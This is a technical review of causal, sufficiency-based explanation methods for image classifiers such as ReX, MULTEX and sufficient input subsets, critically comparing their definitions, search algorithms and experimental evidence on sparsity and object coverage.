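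Turning one pixel switch off doesn't turn another on as a backup, so the test reduces to finding a set of switches that changes the outcome when flipped and has no unnecessary members.

Which pixels count as an actual cause depends on whether we start with the full image or a blank one. In the full image, an actual cause of the class is a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the class. In the blank image, the outcome to explain is the absence of that class, and its actual cause is a minimal set of pixels that restores the class when shown. Chockler and colleagues prove that this second kind of set is an actual cause, provided that the blank image has a different class from the original. They define an explanation as a set of this kind, although the set found from the full image seems closer to an ordinary answer to "why did the classifier call this a ladybug?"

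### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler separate these possibilities:

- A sufficient set gives the original class when everything else is masked.
- A necessary set changes the class when it is masked and everything else is shown.
- A complete set is both sufficient and necessary.
- A 1-complete set is a complete set that also gives the original confidence.

The first three must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside them would pass the same test. A minimal set isn't always the smallest one that passes. *FAME* (2026) gives an example with three features, in which the first is sufficient alone, while the second and third are sufficient together but not separately. That pair is minimal, even though the first feature is a smaller sufficient set.

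The table shows how the sets differ for three classifiers, each applied to an image with patches A, B and C. The last column gives each patch's responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it.

| Class stays the same if | Sufficient sets | Necessary sets | Complete sets | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one patch is visible | A; B; C | ABC | ABC | 1 |
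| Any two are visible | AB; AC; BC | AB; AC; BC | AB; AC; BC | 1/2 |
| All three are visible | ABC | A; B; C | ABC | 1/3 |

Panda and colleagues trained their selector to find something like a necessary set and then tested whether it was sufficient. The same sets pass both tests only in the middle row.

Responsibility also handles redundant evidence better than the causal strength of single patches does. In the earlier example of a majority vote among three same-colour patches, each patch has zero causal strength, but in the similar case in the middle row, each patch has a responsibility of 1/2.

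Under these definitions, if the classifier gives a blank image the same class as the original image, the only minimal sufficient set is empty. This should be rare with a thousand classes, but if a classifier of 3s and 8s labels a blank image "3", every image it classifies as a 3 has an empty explanation.

### The ReX search

Finding these sets exactly is intractable. One smaller sufficient set is enough to show that a candidate isn't minimal, but confirming that it is minimal can require ruling out every smaller set inside it. Chockler and colleagues prove that this decision problem is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is likely to exist. Their program, ReX, approximates the answer:

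1. ReX divides the image into four rectangles at random.
2. It queries the classifier on the combinations of visible rectangles. There are 15 non-empty combinations, but the class of the full image is already known, so this takes 14 queries.
3. It gives each rectangle a responsibility based on the combinations that keep the original class. A rectangle that is sufficient alone gets 1, and two that are only sufficient together get 1/2 each.
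4. It divides the responsible rectangles into four again and repeats the test. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one fully visible while dividing the other, and then swaps them.
5. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility.
6. It repeats the process from 20 random starting divisions, spreads each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels, and combines the results into a map.
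7. Starting from a blank image, it reveals pixels in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

By default, ReX only subdivides the smallest combination that works, which saves queries but can miss other evidence. The last step also never removes a pixel that later turns out to be unnecessary, so the result is always sufficient but may not be minimal.

The pseudocode for step 3 doesn't match the definition of responsibility. The pseudocode finds the fewest other rectangles that must be masked before masking this one changes the class, adds one, and takes the reciprocal. For the three classifiers in the table, this gives 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which reverses the order given by the definition. The worked example in the same paper follows the definition. So does the summary of ReX in *You Only Explain Once* (2023), where five parts that are sufficient only together get 1/5 each.

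The search is repeated because a single division can cut through the object. If the important region is in the centre, all four rectangles may be equally necessary, so that division does not help locate the evidence. Chockler and colleagues illustrate the effect of repetition with an image of a bus partly hidden by a person. The map was crude after one run, but further runs produced separate peaks on either side of the person. After 100 runs, the strongest peak was around the rear tyre, which was sufficient by itself. An explanation based on the front tyre also needed a small piece of the rear one.

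The number of queries grows at most linearly with the number of pixels. To find a complete set, Kelly and Chockler use the same ranking and update two images at once, revealing pixels in a blank image and masking the same pixels in the original. They stop when the classifier assigns the original class to the first image with enough confidence and no longer assigns it to the second. Computing all the types of explanation took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50 and 16 seconds for Swin_t, a vision transformer. A trained selector is much faster per image but must be trained first.

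### How large the sets are

Kelly and Chockler tested ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t on about 4,000 ImageNet validation images and on two other collections, PascalVOC 2012 and ECSSD, which contains complex scenes. They also used the same procedure to extract pixel sets from LIME and Grad-CAM rankings. The table gives the average share of the image that each set covers.

| Ranking | Sufficient set | 1-complete set |
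|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% on ResNet50, 61% on Swin_t | 59% |

The ranking strongly affects the size of the sufficient set but has little effect on the size of the 1-complete set. This may be partly because the procedure adds pixels until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places. An added pixel can move the confidence past that target, and the search then has to continue. The 53% therefore shouldn't be read as the amount of evidence the classifier needs.

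In the washbasin photograph, for example, the sufficient set kept the class but little of the original confidence of 0.6. The complete set raised the confidence to 0.757. Kelly and Chockler then added what they call adjustment pixels to bring it back to 0.6, at which point the set covered 82% of the image. The adjustment pixels lowered the confidence even though the network also classified them as a washbasin on their own.

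Masking the complete set shows which class the remaining pixels support. It changed the label from washbasin to toilet seat, from ladybug to leaf beetle, and from colobus monkey to guenon, another kind of monkey. In the monkey picture, the complete set covered the muzzle, which suggests that ResNet50 used the muzzle to tell the two apart. The new class was usually fairly close to the original in ImageNet's hierarchy of categories. In one exception, MobileNet misclassified a picture as an ox with a confidence of 0.29, and masking the complete set changed the label to moped.

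### When more pixels change the class

A classifier is monotonic, in the sense that matters here, if revealing more of an image never loses a class that the visible part already gives. ResNet50 isn't, since adding a few pixels to the small part of a photograph that it classified as a ladybug changed its answer to newt. (Kelly and Chockler give the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another.)

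This is a problem for any method that ranks patches and keeps the top $k$. Suppose a classifier outputs "ladybug" for patch A alone and for A, B and C together, but "newt" for A and C. If a method ranks the patches in the order A, C, B, its selection gives "ladybug" at $k=1$, "newt" at $k=2$ and "ladybug" again at $k=3$. Testing a single value of $k$ can therefore make important patches look unimportant, or miss that a sufficient set may stop being sufficient when slightly more of the image is visible.

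Fixing $k$ in advance makes this worse, because the method never checks nearby values. ReX also keeps the top of a ranking, but it queries the classifier as it adds pixels and stops when the set is sufficient. It doesn't test larger sets, so it can stop just before the class changes, as with the ladybug. A user could test any selection for this problem by adding a few random patches from the original image and querying the classifier again.

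Adding a patch to a fixed set never lowers $I(X_S;Y)$, because an observer can ignore the patch if it doesn't help. But every visible pixel enters the classifier's computation, so the added patch can change the result. A larger set can therefore be more informative about the classifier's original output in L2X's sense and still fail to reproduce it.

Non-monotonicity also makes it harder to verify that a sufficient set is minimal. With a monotonic classifier, checking a set of 2,173 pixels (the average for ReX) would take 2,173 queries, each masking one pixel of the set. If every query changed the class, no smaller subset would be sufficient. Without monotonicity, removing two pixels might restore a class that was lost by removing one, so the single-pixel checks can't rule out subsets missing two or more pixels.

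A sufficient set and a necessary set can have no pixels in common. In the newt example, A is sufficient, while B is necessary because masking it leaves A and C, which changes the class. This can't happen with a monotonic classifier. If the two sets were disjoint, masking the necessary set would have to change the class, but the sufficient set would still be visible, so a monotonic classifier would have to keep the class the same.

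Kelly and Chockler demonstrate non-monotonicity with individual images, so their examples don't show how common it is. In all of Panda and colleagues' experiments, average post-hoc accuracy rose with $k$, but this average can rise even when some images lose their original class.

### Several explanations of one image

The number of minimal sufficient sets can be enormous. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, show that an image with $n$ pixels has at most

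$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$$

such sets. A classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green reaches this limit on an all-green image with an even number of pixels. For 49 patches the limit is about 63 trillion. Most of these sets would overlap heavily, so a more useful question is how many separate regions are each enough to give the class.

The MULTEX program starts from ReX's responsibility map and places a circular searchlight on the image. It shows the classifier only the pixels inside the circle. If the classifier doesn't output the original class, MULTEX enlarges the circle and then moves it towards areas of higher responsibility. Once it finds a sufficient region, it removes redundant pixels. At the end, it discards regions that overlap too much.

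For ResNet50, MULTEX found at least two non-overlapping sufficient sets in 3,590 of 3,923 ImageNet images, or 92%. When each set also had to reach 90% of the original confidence, the number fell to 1,871, or 48%. So one region is rarely the only explanation, but many of the alternatives produce the same class with less confidence.

Showing only one explanation can hide a fault in the classifier. ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tennis player as a racket. Two of the sufficient sets included part of the racket, with confidences of about 0.23, and another showed part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. Someone shown only one of the racket sets would think the network had recognised the racket, and would not learn that part of the shorts was enough to produce the same classification.

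The count depends on the standard for sufficiency. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, look for groups of superpixels that keep at least 90% of the original class score when the rest of the image is blurred. They search for several groups per image and translate them into parts, such as a bird's head and wing, to find combinations that explain many images of the same class. Their method builds on SAG, an earlier program. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening criticise SAG for not requiring the original class to remain the top prediction. At the 90% threshold, 94% of SAG's explanations still met that requirement, but at a threshold of 1% only 2% did.

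Multiple explanations can also lead to a poor deletion score, even when the pixels are ranked well. Chockler and colleagues found four separate sufficient sets in a photograph of a starfish. Masking pixels in order of responsibility lowered the confidence slowly, because evidence remained in the other regions. The deletion score was therefore poor (0.32, where lower is better), although the insertion score was good (0.97). A picture of a bison with only one sufficient set had a deletion score of 0.1.

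### Independent switches and correlated pixels

Panda and colleagues assume that different patches vary independently across images, which is false for photographs. ReX only requires independence between the switches that mask pixels, so that masking one pixel doesn't mask or reveal another. The values of neighbouring pixels can still be strongly correlated. Chockler and colleagues point out that placing an object in front of a cat's ear doesn't change the pixels that show the cat's eye.

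Chockler and Halpern warned that existing methods ignore connections between pixels, and imagined a pair in which turning on the first turns off the second. Such a connection could matter in a faulty camera or screen, but it shouldn't matter for explaining a classifier's response to an image file, because anyone editing the file can change one pixel without affecting the others.

The switch approach also avoids choosing patches that the classifier ignores, a mistake that can result from using either kind of mutual information. No minimal sufficient or necessary set can contain an ignored patch, however strongly it is correlated with the patches the classifier uses, because removing it from the set would never affect the test. But ReX's sets are approximate and can contain ignored pixels, since its rectangles may include them and its last step doesn't remove them.

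However, correlation helps the search. ReX assumes that important pixels lie inside important rectangles. This assumption usually holds because the pixels of an object are close together, but it could fail on an image altered by an attacker, where a few scattered pixels may determine the class.

The main drawback of using no distribution is that the answer depends on one mask value. A minimal sufficient set for one mask may be neither minimal nor sufficient for another. A causal score with random replacements compares a patch with its usual range of contents, while ReX compares it with the mask. A pixel that already equals the mask value can't belong to any minimal set, even if the classifier relies on it. Kelly and Chockler allow the mask to be another image instead of a constant, but they used a constant of 0 in their experiments.

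### The link to logic-based explanations

Researchers in logic had already defined explanations with a stronger guarantee. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features that guarantees the class whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the class when given new values. It resembles a necessary set, except that the features may take any values, not just the mask value.

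Kelly and Chockler prove that abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of pixels that remain sufficient in every context, meaning for every choice of values for the other pixels. An ordinary sufficient set only has to work on one masked background, so it may not be an abductive explanation. For example, the ladybug's sufficient set gave the right class on a blank background, but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the class, so the set can't be an abductive explanation.

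If the blank background is one of the contexts, every set with the stronger guarantee contains an ordinary sufficient set. (Kelly and Chockler state the reverse inclusion, but their definitions imply this one.) The guarantee can therefore require many more pixels. *EXP-CAM* (2025) compares abductive explanations of a small MNIST classifier with sets chosen to preserve its predicted class and confidence. The abductive explanations covered large parts of the digit, while the other sets used 1–2% of the pixels, or about 8 to 16. Sets this small may reflect how the classifier responds to a few isolated pixels more than how it recognises a digit.

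*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reviews algorithms that use verification software to find provably sufficient sets for general neural networks. Kelly and Chockler therefore overgeneralize when they argue that logic-based methods are unsuitable for image classifiers because efficient computation requires a monotonic or linear model. However, the algorithms guarantee sufficiency only for changes within a bounded distance of the original input, so they could prove that small changes to the background don't matter without proving that the class would survive a completely different background.

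Even when a set of pixels is guaranteed to preserve the predicted class, the classifier's confidence can change. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) makes this point about abductive explanations and extends them to cover confidence. Ordinary sufficient sets have the same weakness, as the washbasin example shows.

### From tumours to counterfactual images

These definitions work less well when the classifier reports that something is absent. If it answers "no tumour" for a brain scan, it may well give the same answer for a blank image, so the sufficient set would be empty. Chockler and Halpern suggest that a good explanation would include pixels from all the places where a tumour is likely. If doctors know the smallest possible size of a tumour, the explanation could be a set of pixels showing healthy tissue, spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them.

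*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* instead presents a method for changing a scan classified as healthy so that the classifier reports disease. The method finds the most similar scan classified as diseased and retrieves that scan's sufficient or complete set, which ReX has computed in advance. It then selects a small rectangle in the healthy scan, at the location of the retrieved set, and moves the pixel values inside it step by step towards values from the set. If the class doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

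The experiments covered 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions, all classified as negative. The version based on complete sets did best when only small changes were allowed. On LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, it changed the class of 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25 and 67% of the skin pictures within 0.48. Methods based on generative networks usually made much larger changes, so on the skin pictures they succeeded more often once such changes were allowed. The same was true of a simple baseline that pastes the complete set from the most similar diseased picture into the healthy one, which could replace the entire lesion.

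The edited scans aren't meant to look like real disease. The method copies pixel values from the diseased scan but not their arrangement, so it can flip the class by brightening a small area that no doctor would mistake for a tumour. Such edits are useful for finding weaknesses in a classifier. However, the comparison doesn't show how much the causal sets contribute, because it doesn't include a version that takes values from randomly chosen pixels of the diseased scan. If that version worked equally well, the changes would be small because of the step-by-step editing, not because of ReX's choice of pixels.

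## Whether causal selections are sparser and cover the object

Panda and colleagues say that their causal selections are "sparser and cover salient objects in the scene". Counting pixels shows whether a selection is sparser, but it is harder to judge whether the selection should cover the object, because the classifier may not be using the object.

### Fewer patches for the same accuracy

In these experiments, every method returns $k$ patches, a number set by the user, so the causal selector's selections are no sparser than L2X's. In *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers*, Tan also compares methods only at fixed sizes, even though INVASE can choose its own.

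A method can still show that it needs fewer patches to reach a given post-hoc accuracy. The causal selector does this for birds and trucks, where the predicted class stayed the same on 72% of images with 30% of the pixels, compared with 66% for L2X with 40% of the pixels. But on the digits and clothes, L2X was always more accurate when it had two more patches than the causal selector. If accuracy rises linearly between the tested patch counts, L2X needs about 4.8 patches to match the causal selector's four on the digits, and INVASE needs about 4.5 to match four of Tan's. The saving on these simple images is therefore about one patch at most.

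When a search stops by itself, the size of the set is measured rather than chosen in advance. Chockler and colleagues ranked the pixels of ImageNet photographs with several methods and revealed them in order until the classifier returned the original class. ReX had the smallest sets on all three classifiers. On ResNet50, its sets averaged 3.3% of the image, compared with 4.9% for Grad-CAM, 6.5% for LIME and 67% for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. On a vision transformer, ReX needed 17% and LIME, the next best, 22%.

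This is the best evidence that a causal ranking leads to sparser sets, but ReX has an advantage because it ranks regions by the same test that determines the size of the set. None of the methods compared with it selects patches by mutual information, so the comparison doesn't show that causal sets are smaller than correlational ones.

The size of a selection also depends on how strongly the method penalises large ones. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) trains a network to draw masks that explain ResNet-18's classifications. With a heavy penalty on area, a mask with about 5% of the pixels kept the label with high confidence. Relaxing the penalties, with the classifier unchanged, made the mask grow until it covered the whole object.

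### Example pictures

Panda and colleagues hypothesise that the sparsest and most class-discriminating features are also the most causal, and Tan starts from nearly the same hypothesis. Neither paper tests it directly, and it fails in simple cases. In the earlier majority-vote example, the classifier ignored the most informative single patch. Conversely, a classifier that decides by the average brightness of the whole image uses every pixel equally, so no small set has much influence. A selector with $k = 4$ would still return four patches for this classifier.

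The evidence on whether the selections cover the object consists of example pictures. Panda and colleagues show selections on the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8, the heel of a shoe, the neck of a T-shirt, and a few birds and trucks. Tan gives examples for more pairs of classes and describes them as closely aligned with human perception. Neither paper reports how often the selected patches fall on the object.

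The digits and clothes can't really test this because their backgrounds are black. Blacking out a black patch changes nothing, so selecting one doesn't improve the causal selector's objective. Selecting the background doesn't help L2X either, because its predictor receives zeros there whether or not the patch is selected. Both methods therefore tend to favour the object, whatever the classifier uses. Only the photographs of birds and trucks are informative, and the selections were worst at preserving the class on those images.

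"Cover" is also the wrong word for a sparse selection. The claim makes more sense if it means that most of the selected pixels lie on the object. If an object fills 30% of a picture and the selection takes up 4%, the selection covers at most about 13% of the object. A selection that shows what separates a 3 from an 8 should leave out the strokes that the two digits share.

### Confident answers from 5% of the pixels

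Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found sparse sets that don't look like any object. They call a classifier's behaviour overinterpretation when it finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. To look for this, they searched for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets $S$ with

$$f_c(x_S)\ge\tau,$$

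where $f_c$ is the classifier's confidence in its original class $c$, and $x_S$ is the image with everything outside $S$ replaced by the average pixel value. ReX only requires the class to stay the same, whereas here the confidence must also reach a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.99.

The search runs backwards from the full image:

1. Try masking each remaining pixel in turn, and record the classifier's confidence.
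2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss reduces the confidence least.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked.
4. Put pixels back, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so this takes about 525,000 queries. For images that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the pixel subsets that kept this confidence averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels.

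Carter and colleagues then kept the last 5% of pixels in every test image. A ResNet18 that classified 95.2% of full images correctly got 94.8% right on these subsets, but only 10.1% on random subsets of the same size, which is no better than guessing. Four people who looked at 100 of the selected subsets got 19.2% right. They got 40.0% right with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half.

These results contradict the idea that a sparse, causally sufficient set of pixels will show a recognisable part of the object. They don't show that the network relies on those pixels when it sees the whole image. The search chooses from a huge number of subsets to find one that makes the network confident, and on average the networks were slightly more confident in the subsets than in the full images. The subsets were also specific to one network. Another ResNet18, trained the same way from a different starting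 point, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. One control would be to run the same search for a class that the image doesn't show. If it also found small subsets that the network classified confidently, the selected pixels would be better evidence of how networks respond to nearly blank images than of why they classified the original images as they did.

Carter and colleagues reply that new networks can learn from the subsets. ResNet18s trained only on the selected 5% of each training image correctly classified 95.0% of the corresponding test subsets, compared with 51.3% for networks trained on random pixels. They conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns that generalise to new images.

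Encoding is another possible explanation. The search picks pixels that support the first network's answer, so the choice of pixels can reveal that answer to the new network. Carter and colleagues ran the search on the predicted class, which prevents the subsets from leaking the true label but still allows them to leak the prediction. Their results suggest that this happened. A ResNet20 trained on full images was 92.5% accurate, but one trained on the subsets chosen by ResNet18 was 94.9% accurate. It is hard to see how a network could do better with a twentieth of the pixels unless the selection passed on the stronger network's predictions. In all six pairings of different architectures, the accuracy was close to that of the network that had chosen the pixels.

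### ImageNet borders

The backward search would need about four billion queries for one ImageNet picture, so Carter and colleagues developed a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. It uses a single gradient calculation to estimate the effect of masking each remaining pixel, removes the 100 pixels that seem least useful, and repeats. The final set is still sufficient, because it is tested on the classifier, but it may be larger than necessary.

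On Inception v3, an older convolutional network, the pixel sets that kept 90% confidence averaged 9.1% of the image. Many of the pixels were near its borders. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. New networks trained on the selected 10% of pixels reached 71.4% accuracy on matching validation images, compared with 77.2% for the original network on full images.

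A random 10% of the pixels gave 64.5%, so most of this accuracy doesn't depend on the search. When a network had five guesses, the random pixels did better than the selected ones, at 85.4% against 83.7%. This may be because the selected pixels reveal the first network's single best guess but show less of the scene.

The search method also affects where the pixels fall. On CIFAR-10, the original search placed many of ResNet20's pixels along the bottom edge. Carter and colleagues traced this to how the program broke ties, and random tie-breaking moved the pixels towards the centre. The gradient version also concentrated pixels at the edges on CIFAR-10, although the original search on the same ResNet18 did not. They point out that every set is sufficient whichever search found it, and that people cannot read the sets from either search. This is a good defence of their main finding, but it leaves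 open how much of the border pattern on ImageNet comes from the network and how much from the search. ReX, which divides images into rectangles, tends to favour compact regions instead.

### Ensembling and input dropout

Two changes to the classifiers made the sufficient subsets larger. One was ensembling, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18s classified 96.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about one percentage point more than a single ResNet18, and needed larger subsets to reach the same confidence. Carter and colleagues suggest that each network relies on different signals, so a subset has to contain the signals that several of them use.

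Input dropout removes a random 20% of each image's pixels during training and testing. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by one to three points but raised it by five to six points on images with noise, blur and other damage. The subsets grew here too, perhaps because the missing pixels disrupted fragile patterns.

Carter and colleagues treat larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation, since people recognised images better when they could see more pixels. This evidence is indirect. People still failed to recognise most images with 30% of the pixels visible, so a subset that grows from 2% to 4% may be just as meaningless. Size also doesn't show whether the added pixels are on the object.

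### The same photograph, fifteen classifiers

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake used ReX to find approximately minimal sufficient sets for 15 classifiers from five families on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average set covered about 5% of the image for the largest ConvNeXt and EVA networks (recent convolutional and transformer designs, respectively) and 23% to 25% for the Inception networks. Set size therefore varies by a factor of up to five between classifiers, a larger difference than the one between ReX and LIME on any one classifier.

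The position changes too. To compare two sets $A$ and $B$, they used the Dice coefficient,

$$\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

which is 0 when the sets share no pixels and 1 when they are identical. Among the best network from each family, the average ranged from 0.14 for EVA and Inception to 0.30 for ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. The low figure partly reflects size. If EVA's small sets lay entirely inside Inception's large ones, the coefficient would still be only about 0.38, while sets placed at random would score about 0.08.

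They also measured the Hausdorff distance, which is the distance from the most isolated pixel in either set to the nearest pixel in the other. It averaged between 79 and 139 pixels, though one stray pixel can make it large. All runs used the same random seed, so they did not measure how much the sets for a single network vary between runs. Many pictures also contain several sufficient regions, and ReX could rank different ones highest for two networks that respond to the same regions.

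Misclassified images had larger sets, by 2.6% of the image area on average. Carter and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where correctly classified images had larger subsets at every confidence threshold. The studies differ in their images, networks, search methods and the errors they include. Carter and colleagues looked only at high-confidence mistakes, while ReX has no such threshold. A low-confidence mistake on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, may need many pixels to reproduce. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake suggest using the size of the set as a warning sign of error, but anyone who does so would first need to check whether their own classifier's errors have larger or smaller sets.

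The two studies also interpret small sets differently. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake suggest that networks with large sets cope less well with masked images. If that were the whole explanation, training with input dropout, which removes pixels, should have made the sets smaller, but it made them larger.

### When the background is the right answer

Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that based its decisions on rulers, which dermatologists had placed beside lesions they already found suspicious. An accurate causal explanation of this classifier must include the ruler and leave out the lesion if the classifier does not use it.

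Suppose a classifier uses the lesion in 70% of pictures and the ruler in the other 30%. A perfectly accurate method then selects the lesion in 70% of pictures, while a method that always selects the lesion, regardless of what the classifier uses, does so in 100%. Ranking the methods by overlap with the object would place the second higher, although its explanations are worse. Kelly and Chockler accept this consequence and say that they don't mean to present causal explanations as easier to interpret than others.

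A low overlap between the selected region and the object can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the classifier relies on the background, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two. Comparing several methods on the same classifier helps, because differences in overlap then come from the methods, but a method can still score well by favouring objects regardless of what the classifier uses.

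### Scores against object masks

With that caution, Chockler and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether causal selections cover the object. They measured the percentage of each sufficient set that fell inside a hand-drawn outline of the object.

| Classifier and images | ReX | LIME | Grad-CAM | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, PascalVOC | 64 | 30 | 32 | 16 |
| ResNet50, ECSSD | 62 | 65 | 67 | 24 |
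| Vision transformer, PascalVOC | 55 | 26 | 17 | 17 |
| Vision transformer, ECSSD | 53 | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| ConvNeXt, PascalVOC | 63 | 30 | 33 | 17 |
| ConvNeXt, ECSSD | 57 | 58 | 68 | 25 |

KernelSHAP's sets covered more than half of each image, so its scores roughly indicate what random pixels would score. ReX scores far above that level everywhere. It leads by a wide margin on PascalVOC but is never the best on ECSSD, where Grad-CAM beats it on both convolutional networks. LIME's scores roughly halve from ECSSD to PascalVOC, as do Grad-CAM's on the convolutional networks, while ReX's barely change. PascalVOC pictures often contain several objects, so the classifier's label may refer to one that the outline leaves out, but that should affect ReX as well. Without an explanation for the difference, these results don't support a general advantage for causal sets.

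Chockler and colleagues add that ReX selects fewer pixels outside the object in absolute terms because its sets are smaller. This is true, but it restates the sparsity result. On ECSSD with ResNet50, the averages imply that the pixels selected outside the object make up about 1.6% of the image with ReX and 2.8% with Grad-CAM.

They also pasted black shapes onto ImageNet photographs without changing the classifier's answer, and checked whether the explanations avoided them. With ResNet50, 97% of the pixels ReX selected fell outside the shapes, against 89% for LIME and 85% for Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP got 92% with sets that covered two thirds of the image, so the shapes probably took up around 8% of each picture. LIME and Grad-CAM therefore selected pixels in the shapes slightly more often than random selection would, while ReX mostly avoided them. This test gives better evidence than comparison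 with an object's outline, because the experimenters know that the shapes were not part of the original evidence for the class.

*3D ReX* (2025) cites earlier work in which ReX's explanations for brain-tumour scans agreed well with outlines drawn by people.

### Planted shortcuts

Experimenters can also plant a cue that they know the classifier will learn. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used CIFAR-10 pictures of dogs, ships and cars with a patch that the network could learn to associate with dogs. A network that has learned this should classify a ship with the patch as a dog. As the patch became more common in training, the paper's method assigned it a larger share of the attribution. The correct explanation of this error is the patch, so a method that always marks the ship would fail the test.

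In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether better overlap with the object means that the classifier has changed. They placed Fashion-MNIST clothes on CIFAR-10 backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in up to 95% of training images. Because they built the images, they could show a network the clothing alone or the shortcut alone and measure which one it used.

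They then tried to steer the networks towards the clothing. Penalising gradients outside the object, or aligning them with its outline, raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer matched the class rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures of the clothing alone raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, but improved the overlap less. The explanations could therefore move onto the object while the network still relied heavily on the shortcut.

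Overlap increased most for gradient-based explanations, which the training had targeted. The increase was smaller and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which change the input and record the response. This somewhat supports methods that intervene on pixels, since training a network to produce gradients that look good doesn't necessarily change how it responds when someone removes the shortcut.

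Dembinsky and colleagues didn't test L2X or the causal selector. The images with a coloured square would suit both methods, because 4 by 4 patches could isolate the square and the shortcut-only test would show how much the network depends on it. A working causal selector should choose the corner if the network relies on the square, and the clothing if it doesn't.
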